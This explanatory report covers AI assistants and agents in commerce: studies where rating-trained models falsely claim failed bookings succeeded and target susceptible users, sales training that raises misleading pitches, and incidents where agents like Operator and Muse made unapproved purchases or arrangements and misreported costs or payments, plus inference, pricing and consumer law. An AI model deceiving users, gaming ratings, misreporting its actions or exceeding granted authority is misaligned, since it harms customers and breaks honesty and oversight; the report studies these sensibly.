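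In one test, the user wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but only the assistant could see the error, and users tended to give poor ratings when it mentioned the failure. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers acknowledge that real tools do not fail every time, but real customers rate many services before they can check them. For example, a traveller might rate a hotel booking before arriving and finding that there is no room.

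Another test used therapy-style conversations about problems such as gambling and overspending. Most simulated users rewarded the model for sound advice, but a minority rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habit. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

The susceptible users were easy to identify because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore tested other clues, using populations in which half the users were susceptible. In one, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations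 with susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

The model used clues about each person to predict what would please them, much as a hotel site learns which customers want quiet. For a few people, what would please them was bad advice.

Ordinary safety tests can easily miss this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Even an audit of 50 randomly chosen real conversations would have about a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tests. In the booking test, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant still discouraged people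 from booking.

Newer models can also single out vulnerable customers when a company gives them a sales goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended, then told the model to promote the other one, without the customer's knowledge. Fourteen models did so, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to choose that option. One model that had always recommended a $420 refund told a customer to take a $150 voucher instead because money was tight.

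That behaviour shows that many models already have the skills that training on sales could reinforce. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Because the behaviour came from an instruction, it does not show that training on sales would produce it.

### Training on simulated sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less truthful. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, and told them to stay true to the product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers and chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments.

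The trained model was tested on 1,024 other products. The table shows how often customers chose its pitch over the original model's, and how often another model judged a pitch misleading.

| Model and training | Customers won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
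| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one misleading pitch, the model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise amounts to only about three extra misleading pitches per 1,024. When El and Zou checked the untrained Llama three times, the misleading share ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a difference that small could be noise. The best evidence comes from a repeat in which the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of life stories. In the repeat, training Llama on pitches and comments raised the misleading share from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 extra pitches per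 1,024, and both sales and misleading claims rose for every model and training method.

The extra deception explains very little of the extra sales, though. Even if each of Llama's three additional misleading pitches had won every customer instead of half, that would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to a gain of about 6 points. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing, perhaps including exaggeration too mild to count as misleading. Training for appeal did not always make the writing less truthful, either. When El and Zou trained Llama to write popular social media posts, the share with invented figures fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

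The simulated customers were unusual, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get home to her aunt and uncle. But 38 real people also compared pitches from the original Llama and the version trained on pitches and comments, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This suggests that the training also made the pitches more appealing to real people, although nobody had to buy anything. The comparison is weaker evidence about deception, because people saw only the two pitches and could not tell which details the model had invented.

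Training a model to bargain for profit can also make it less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers exchange messages and offers over goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer had a maximum. They trained Qwen3-8B to capture as much of the gap between those prices as possible, with no reward for lying.

Training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap between what the goods were worth to the seller and to the buyer, depending on the training method. If rice was worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer, 47% of the gap would add 47 cents to the price. With the method that produced the larger rise, buyers on average paid more than the goods were worth to them. GPT-5.2 rated the seller's honesty up to 0.72 points lower after training, on a scale from 0 to 4.

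When the researchers removed the messages in one set of tests, the trained seller still got high prices but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. The high prices came mainly from aggressive offers, and the messages seem to have helped persuade the buyer to accept them. The buyer was a copy of the same small model without the seller's training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have not tested whether a person would accept such a price for soap.

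### Customers and checks the simulations leave out

Simulated customers may be easier to mislead than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 49% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and people were more likely to accuse the agent of being ridiculous. But a language model may know more than the person it plays. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that one GPT model disputed an assistant's claims mainly when they were wrong, and even corrected views it was supposed to hold. Training against such a customer could teach an assistant to avoid lies that real shoppers would believe.

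Before customers use a sales agent, companies can also train it on what it must not promise. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained partly on which replies came before a purchase, booking or other progress towards a sale. In a test of following shop policy, the model completed 65% of tasks before any sales training and 58% after sales training that left out examples of what it must not promise. Adding 34,000 such examples raised this to 73% and barely changed its score on a sales test.

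In a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its turns, against 0.56% for an agent based on GPT-5.2. Returns, cancellations and complaints did not rise. Both agents had filters that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so the trial does not show how the agents would behave without those checks. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review. Still, the result suggests that training an agent to sell need not make it less truthful if the training also penalises false promises.

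Some companies already train chatbots to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The best versions raised the depth of engagement by up to 19.4% in seven-day tests. Because user signals were noisy, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements and used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats only to help select training examples. This limits but does not remove the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied, since the goal was still engagement.

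The long-term recommenders in use may also be much weaker than the simulated one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that successive improvements to a YouTube recommender trained this way each changed watch time by less than 1%. But neither watch time nor a week of chat data can show whether people's tastes changed.

### What field data would settle

A hotel site could test whether its rankings change customers' tastes by randomly assigning customers to one of three rankings for a year. One would maximise the next booking, another would maximise bookings over several years, and the third would be mostly random. The site would then show everyone the same shuffled list of hotels. If customers from the long-term group still chose resorts more often than the others, their tastes had probably changed. If all three groups chose alike, and were large enough to rule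 out a meaningful difference, that would be evidence that the rankings don't change tastes.

The shared list is essential. In the short-video experiment, people watched more for weeks after the bedtime campaign, but the platform had also started showing them more celebrity videos, so their behaviour could have changed even if their tastes had not.

A lasting difference could still be benign, since some customers may have discovered that they like resorts. The site could explain how it had ranked the hotels and ask these customers whether they were still glad of the change. It could also check whether they chose resorts when booking elsewhere.

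A company could test for deception by keeping an old version of its assistant and randomly assigning customers to that version or to one trained on sales or ratings. Auditors who did not know which version each customer had used would compare the assistants' claims with product data and booking records. The company would need to report results separately for customers who seem easy to persuade. If these customers made up 2% of the total and their complaint rate rose from 1% to 4% while everyone else's stayed at 1%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.06%.

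## Overreach in inference, purchasing and pricing

*Overreach* is making inferences, purchases or pricing decisions that go beyond what a customer has agreed to or would accept. A hotel site overreaches if it infers that a guest is pregnant before she has told anyone, charges her card for a larger room she never approved, or raises the price because she seems desperate for rest. Being truthful and right about what she wants does not excuse any of these. The inference and the price increase would do less harm if the site had guessed wrong.

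### Traits people have not chosen to reveal

The most famous story of unwanted inference comes from Charles Duhigg's 2012 article in the New York Times Magazine, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, had found about 25 products that together predicted whether a shopper was pregnant and roughly when she was due. They included unscented lotion and supplements such as zinc and magnesium. Duhigg reports that a man near Minneapolis complained to a store manager that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes and cots. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised to him, because he had since learned that his daughter was pregnant.

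Pole described the prediction programme to Duhigg on the record, so that part is fairly well sourced. The Minneapolis episode rests on the account of one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but would not address each one.

Even if the episode happened as told, it doesn't show that the model had singled out the daughter. Suppose 2% of shoppers are pregnant, and the model flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else (invented figures). Out of 1,000 shoppers, it flags 16 who are pregnant and 49 who are not, so about three-quarters of the coupons go to shoppers who aren't pregnant. Those shoppers throw the coupons away, and their cases go unreported.

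A Target executive told Duhigg that the company had begun mixing offers for baby products with offers for things like lawnmowers and wine glasses, so that the baby offers would look random. This detail in the article is less famous but seems more important, because customers can't object to an inference if they can't tell that a company has made it.

Target needed purchase records and a statistician, but a language model can make similar inferences from ordinary text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, age, sex, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the reference answer about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, which points to Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The models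 could still infer traits after software had removed names and places from the text, because clues like this one remained.

The reference answers came from human annotators rather than the users, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human guesses. But the annotators could look things up and see which forums people had posted in, and they took far longer than GPT-4. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and current models are unlikely to be worse at this.

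Consumer assistants now routinely make such inferences. *What AI Knows About the Traveler* (Metze, 2026), a marketing agency's report for the hotel industry, describes how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others summarise what they have learned about users from past chats. Some can also read email and calendars. Metze imagines three people asking where to stay for a week in Maui. The one who has mentioned children's swimming lessons gets family resorts, the one who talks about tasting menus gets luxury suites, and the one who once asked about hostels gets guesthouses, and none of them knows what the assistant left out. The summaries can also be wrong or out of date. Metze notes that a stored "lives in Manchester" can affect recommendations for months after a move, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what the assistant derived from it.

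People object more to an inference when they know where it came from. In a 2009 telephone survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 66% of American adults said they did not want adverts tailored to their interests. When interviewers described common ways of collecting the data, such as following people across websites, the share who objected rose to between 73% and 86%. The survey is old, and people can object in a phone interview without giving anything up. Still, it suggests that some customers accept a company's inferences because they don't know how the company made them.

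### Rules on inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process them. In August 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection can cover data that reveal such traits only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that a partner's name can count as special category data because a reader can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

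The Court applied this reasoning to shopping in October 2024, when it ruled in a dispute between two pharmacists (C-21/23) that an order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. A probable link to the buyer's own health was enough, even though the buyer might be ordering for someone else.

Travel bookings contain similar clues. A search for step-free rooms suggests a disability, and a kosher meal request suggests a religion. The rulings are hard to apply in practice because almost any purchase reveals something sensitive when combined with enough other data, and a site could hardly treat every hotel search as a medical record. The safest reading for a travel company is probably that it needs explicit consent before it records disability or religion in a customer's profile, whether the customer supplied the fact or a model inferred it. A preference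 for small hotels gets only the GDPR's ordinary protections.

California's Consumer Privacy Act differs in covering ordinary inferences as well as sensitive ones. It counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from personal data to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers who ask to see their data are entitled to see these inferences too, including ones the business generated internally. The business does not have to reveal the algorithm behind them if the algorithm is a trade secret.

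Under that rule, the traveller who dislikes large hotels could ask a covered company for its profile of them and find "prefers properties under 20 rooms". They might learn something about themselves or discover a mistake. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information the business collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes a conclusion the business reached itself.

### Purchases without approval

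In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The columnist logged in to several grocery services so that Operator could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. A few minutes later the columnist's phone showed a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip and fees, which brought the total to $31.43, but it reported the cost as $19.68.

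Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that it had made a mistake and promised stricter confirmation requirements. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies the purchase as unintentional.

In this case the agent knew the preference because the columnist had stated it. Operator did badly on price, but its more serious mistake was about *authority*, meaning what the user had permitted it to do. Authority is easy to confuse with preference. Someone who searches for cheap eggs probably wants eggs, so an agent that estimates only what people want may be 95% confident and order them. The earlier rule for asking or acting could allow the order at that level of confidence, but the rule assumes the user has already put the agent in charge of buying.

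Current agents have made mistakes too. A journalist for The Information asked Meta's Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, and described the result in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written summary, Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, when the payment had actually gone through. Muse had also made two separate reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

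Muse had the hotel, dates and number of nights right, so better preference inference would not have prevented the second booking. The false report made matters worse, because a customer who believes a payment failed will naturally try again.

The best-documented Muse incident involved a sale rather than a purchase. In September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto used Muse to handle a keyboard listing on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots in which Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb did not know anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, adds that Muse's reply implied Robb was at home when he was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without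 the keyboard.

Robb had turned on a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, but expected it to ask again before inviting somebody over. Meta was still investigating when Sood wrote, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) treats the episode as a question about how much access agents should have, but it also raises the question of how an agent should interpret a permission. "Reply to buyers" can plausibly include arranging a pickup, since these conversations usually end that way, but it can just as plausibly exclude giving a stranger your address. People often realise they would have forbidden something only after an agent has done it, so their permissions can be as incompletely formed as their preferences.

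Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, cites unnamed sources who say that large American banks are detecting outside agents in customer accounts, and that some of these agents seem to be acting independently of their users' instructions. In most cases, the customer willingly gave the agent a password, which breaks the bank's rules. Many banks can't tell from their own records whether an agent is acting as the customer wished. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms, though sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not move money.

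*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned in September that shopping agents might be developing faster than consumer protections. Banks have reason to stress the danger, since they may have to handle the disputes and agents could send payments through other companies.

None of this shows how often such mistakes happen. More than 10 million people have tried Muse, so a few published mistakes could reflect one error in a million tasks, or thousands of errors that people fixed themselves and never mentioned. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many agent purchases customers cancel or dispute as unapproved, along with the same figure for purchases people make themselves.

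### How many travellers would let an agent book alone

Articles on AI and travel often say that only 2% to 5% of travellers would let AI book without supervision. Metze gives that range and credits research by Skift and McKinsey. The 2% comes from Skift Research, probably from the survey behind *State of Travel 2025*, which Skift published in July 2025. Skift's wording is that only 2% of the US travellers it surveyed *want* an AI tool to handle the whole booking process. That is a stricter test than whether they would *let* one do so, since someone might prefer to choose their own hotel and still be content for an agent to book the airport train. The origin of the 5% is less clear.

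Other surveys, which asked different questions, have produced higher figures. They include an Accenture survey of nearly 3,000 consumers (reported by Customer Experience Dive), an Expedia survey of more than 5,700 adults in the US, UK and India (reported by Travel Weekly), and a survey of Americans by the security company HUMAN (reported by PPC Land).

| Survey | What people said about AI | Share |
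|---|---|---|
| Skift | Want it to handle the whole booking process | 2% |
| Accenture | Would allow it to shop and pay on its own | 7% |
| Expedia | Feel comfortable booking through an AI platform | 8% |
| HUMAN | Comfortable if it books without asking each time, within a set budget and preferences | 12% |
| HUMAN | Comfortable if it asks for final approval before payment | 43% |

The last two rows are the most useful because they come from the same survey. Requiring approval before payment raises the share who are comfortable from 12% to 43%. Without approval, 82% are uncomfortable even though the traveller has already set a budget and preferences. So a better preference profile would not by itself make these people comfortable. They may doubt that the agent will follow the profile, or want to make the decision themselves.

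All of these polls come from companies with something to sell. Expedia, itself a travel brand, found that 68% prefer to book with a trusted travel brand. HUMAN sells protection against bots, although in its summary on the HUMAN Security blog it also stresses that 54% would be comfortable with AI planning a holiday from start to finish. Global Rescue, which sells travel protection, found that 79% were uncomfortable with AI booking flights, hotels or activities without their approval, according to PAX News. Only 18% of those respondents had heard of agentic AI before the survey.

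When people are asked about an unfamiliar product, they may form their preferences as they answer. Many people were once reluctant to type a card number into a website. Millions have since shopped with Muse, though the published figures do not separate purchases that users approved from any that Muse made alone. The surveys do support the conclusion that a company cannot take a customer's silence as permission to buy, because most people today would say no.

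### Who bears the loss

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a friend who borrows your credit card. If the friend buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised because you handed over the card. The article relies on Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company and so has an interest in the problem, but American payment law partly supports the comparison.

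For credit cards, federal law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 for *unauthorised use*. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The egg buyer never gave Operator actual authority to buy. But Operator was logged in to an account with a saved card, so it would have looked authorised to Instacart, and the eggs did arrive. A claim of unauthorised use would therefore be weak. A similar rule for debit cards excludes payments by anyone the customer gave the card or access code to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote both rules with people who borrow a card in mind, and it is uncertain how far they apply to software.

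EU payment law gives the customer a stronger starting position. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent. But the bank may argue that a customer who gave an agent their password was grossly negligent, and gross negligence can shift the loss back to the customer.

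Contract law mostly protects the shop when a buyer's software agent makes a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a site that gives them no chance to correct it. It does not clearly cover mistakes by the buyer's own agent. The buyer can try to recover the money from the agent's maker, but the maker's terms of service may limit what it owes.

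A company is less able to disclaim responsibility for its own assistant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A traveller misled by a hotel's assistant therefore has a clearer claim against the hotel than one whose own agent misread the hotel's page.

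In April 2026 American Express announced a private remedy, protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). Kiplinger described the protection in November as already available to cardholders, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as coming "in the future". It will apply only if the cardholder authorised a registered agent to make a purchase and the agent sent American Express a verified record of what the customer intended. It would not cover the eggs Operator bought, because the customer had not authorised any purchase.

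Many disputes over agents' purchases lack a record that connects the charge to the customer's instructions. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's maker can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The shop saw only an access token, a digital pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier.

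Luitel proposes that the agent's maker turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The customer would approve these limits before the agent starts, and the shop would refuse any sale outside them. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require authorised agents to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify what a user has delegated. It would not expressly require records that link the agent, the shop and the payment service.

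A verifiable instruction would settle the case of the shirt but not the case of Robb's keyboard, because everyone could agree on which setting Robb had switched on and still disagree about what it allowed.

### Prices that depend on need

A site can also use an inference about how badly someone wants a room to set its price. Suppose three travellers want identical rooms. One would pay up to €150. Another has missed a connection, is worn out and would pay €220. The third would pay only €90. If the site must set a single price, it earns the most at €150, where two people buy and it takes €300, compared with €270 at €90 and €220 at €220. If it can tell the three apart, it can charge each their limit and earn €460. The worn-out traveller then pays €70 more for an identical room, while the third gets a room they could not otherwise have afforded.

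In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used randomised prices at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to estimate the effect of charging each business customer according to its predicted willingness to pay. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices would raise profits and leave customers worse off as a group, but more than 60% of customers would pay less.

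Most people nevertheless object strongly to paying more because someone has found out that they have no alternative. In a Canadian telephone survey published in 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move, and therefore raises the rent by an extra $40 a month. Of 157 people, 91% called this use of an accurate inference unfair.

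In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies, including the airline pricing software seller PROS, to explain their part in what it calls *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set individual prices or offers. In January 2025 FTC staff published initial findings that the companies' tools could draw on location, demographics, browsing history and even mouse movements. The companies that staff studied had worked with at least 250 clients. To avoid revealing confidential information, staff used hypothetical examples, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the results. The findings show what the tools can do, but not how often sellers use them to charge two people different prices for the same product.

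For travel, the public evidence is much stronger for personalised selection than for personalised prices:

- In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that the travel site Orbitz had found Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, and had started showing them different and sometimes costlier ones. Orbitz did not charge them more for the same room.
- In 2014 Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared results for real users with results from control accounts on 16 shopping and travel sites. They found personalised results or prices on five of the six travel sites. Some of the differences were discounts for members or people on phones.
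- A European Commission study from 2018 looked at 160 websites, including ones selling flights and hotel rooms. About 61% personalised the order of their offers. Price differences for identical products appeared in only 6% of comparisons, and were typically below 2%.

These studies predate current AI pricing systems. In July 2025 Delta Air Lines said it planned to use AI from Fetcherr to help set 20% of its domestic fares by the end of that year. After several senators asked whether this meant individual prices, Delta replied that it did not target customers with fares based on their personal data and had no plans to. No public evidence contradicts this. Airlines constantly change fares for reasons unrelated to who is searching, so a higher price on a traveller's second visit is little evidence of personalised pricing.

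Companies can detect a customer's urgency. In 2016 Keith Chen, then head of economic research at Uber, told the American broadcaster NPR that people were more willing to accept higher fares when their phone battery was low. Uber's app had access to the battery level so that it could save power, and Chen said the company did not use it to set fares. A travel company can see that someone is searching at 1 a.m. for a room that same night. An auditor could test whether urgency affects the price by searching for the same room at the same moment from two accounts, one with a cancelled flight and one without.

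New York allows businesses to set prices by algorithm using a customer's personal data, but its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires most that do so to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". They do not have to reveal which data they used, or whether the price went up or down. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. A retail trade group argued that the notice violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month.

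Since May 2022, the EU has similarly required online sellers to tell consumers if automated decision-making has personalised a price. The rule covers hotel rooms but not air fares, because the consumer law that contains it exempts most passenger transport. The rule also does not cover prices that change for everyone as demand changes.

Both rules assume that the buyer is looking at the page. An agent that books the room may read the notice and never mention it, because the traveller asked only for somewhere to sleep. The steering experiments also give little reason to expect a label to have much effect on people who do see it. But an agent could make better use of the notice than a tired human, for example by repeating the search without logging in.

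### General rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and this ban also requires significant harm. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

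The persuasive chatbot in the e-book study might well meet the first two conditions. It would almost certainly not meet the last, because the worst outcome was that someone ended up with a $7 book they liked less than another. The ban covers severe cases, so most ordinary commercial steering falls outside it.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has no such harm threshold, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small businesses. A marketplace such as Booking.com falls under it, but a personal agent that talks to one user in private may not count as an online platform. The article does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, which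 excludes much of what happens between a business and a consumer.

Most of the protection therefore comes from that directive, which dates from 2005. It bans misleading statements and omissions, and also *aggressive practices*, which include knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The European Commission plans to fill the remaining gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, whose targets include manipulative design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would not become law until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text.

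US federal law has no equivalent of Article 5. Instead, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in general terms. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, though many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

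### A paid upgrade for an exhausted traveller

Suppose the traveller's flight reaches Lisbon at 1 a.m., five hours late. Their agent has tracked the delay and read their message telling a friend they haven't slept since Tuesday. It infers that they are exhausted. It swaps their standard room for a quiet one on the top floor and charges the extra €60 to a saved card, and the traveller learns of both changes only at the front desk.

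Inferring that someone is tired after a delay may be lawful if the agent does nothing more, since such tiredness is hardly a medical fact. But if the agent relied on months of sleep data from a watch, European regulators could well treat the result as health data, which would require explicit consent. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover this inference, because they concern biometric data and the act's introductory text excludes physical states such as fatigue.

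The bans on manipulation fit this case poorly because they protect people from being pushed into bad decisions, and this traveller has not made a decision. The loss is also only €60, and the AI Act does not list exhaustion as a vulnerability. The stronger objection is that the traveller never agreed to the charge.

When an agent adds an upgrade without asking, the consumer's legal position depends on whose agent it was. If it belonged to the booking site, EU consumer law requires the site to obtain express consent for any payment beyond the agreed price. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and the consumer can reclaim the money. Air fares have a matching rule, under which passengers must opt in to optional extras. An upgrade selected by the site's own software seems similar to a pre-ticked box. In the US, the closest precedent is the FTC's case against Amazon over children's in-app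 purchases. In 2016 a federal court found that billing parents without their informed consent was unfair, and Amazon later agreed to refunds of up to $70 million.

If the agent belonged to the traveller, the hotel received a clear acceptance from software that appeared to act for its guest. The dispute is then about what the traveller had allowed the agent to do, and the traveller may have to bear the cost. The traveller also can't rely on the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases, which does not cover accommodation for specific dates.

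Asking first would solve the consent problem, but the rules on manipulation would then apply to how the agent asks. An honest question, such as "There's a quieter room for €60 more. Do you want it?", is persuasion at most. If the agent adds that only one such room is left when there are ten, it has deceived the traveller, which both EU and US law prohibit. If it hides that the hotel pays it a commission, it has probably left out something that mattered to the choice. The hardest case is an agent that asks truthfully but waits until 1 a.m. because it has learned that this person agrees to almost anything when tired. The directive's ban on exploiting circumstances that impair judgement might apply, but a court would have to decide whether a late flight is serious enough. If the upgrade cost €40 in the afternoon and the site raised the price because of the delay, New York's law would require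 a notice, and EU law would require the site to disclose the personalised price.

The traveller may be grateful for the room and still object to an agent that spends their money without asking. If they do not mind, they could give permission in advance, for example for upgrades of up to €80 on nights when they arrive after midnight. The agent would then need to infer only whether they are tired that night. It is unclear under existing consumer law whether such a standing instruction counts as express consent to a particular charge, and Robb's experience suggests that people may not anticipate everything a standing permission will cover.
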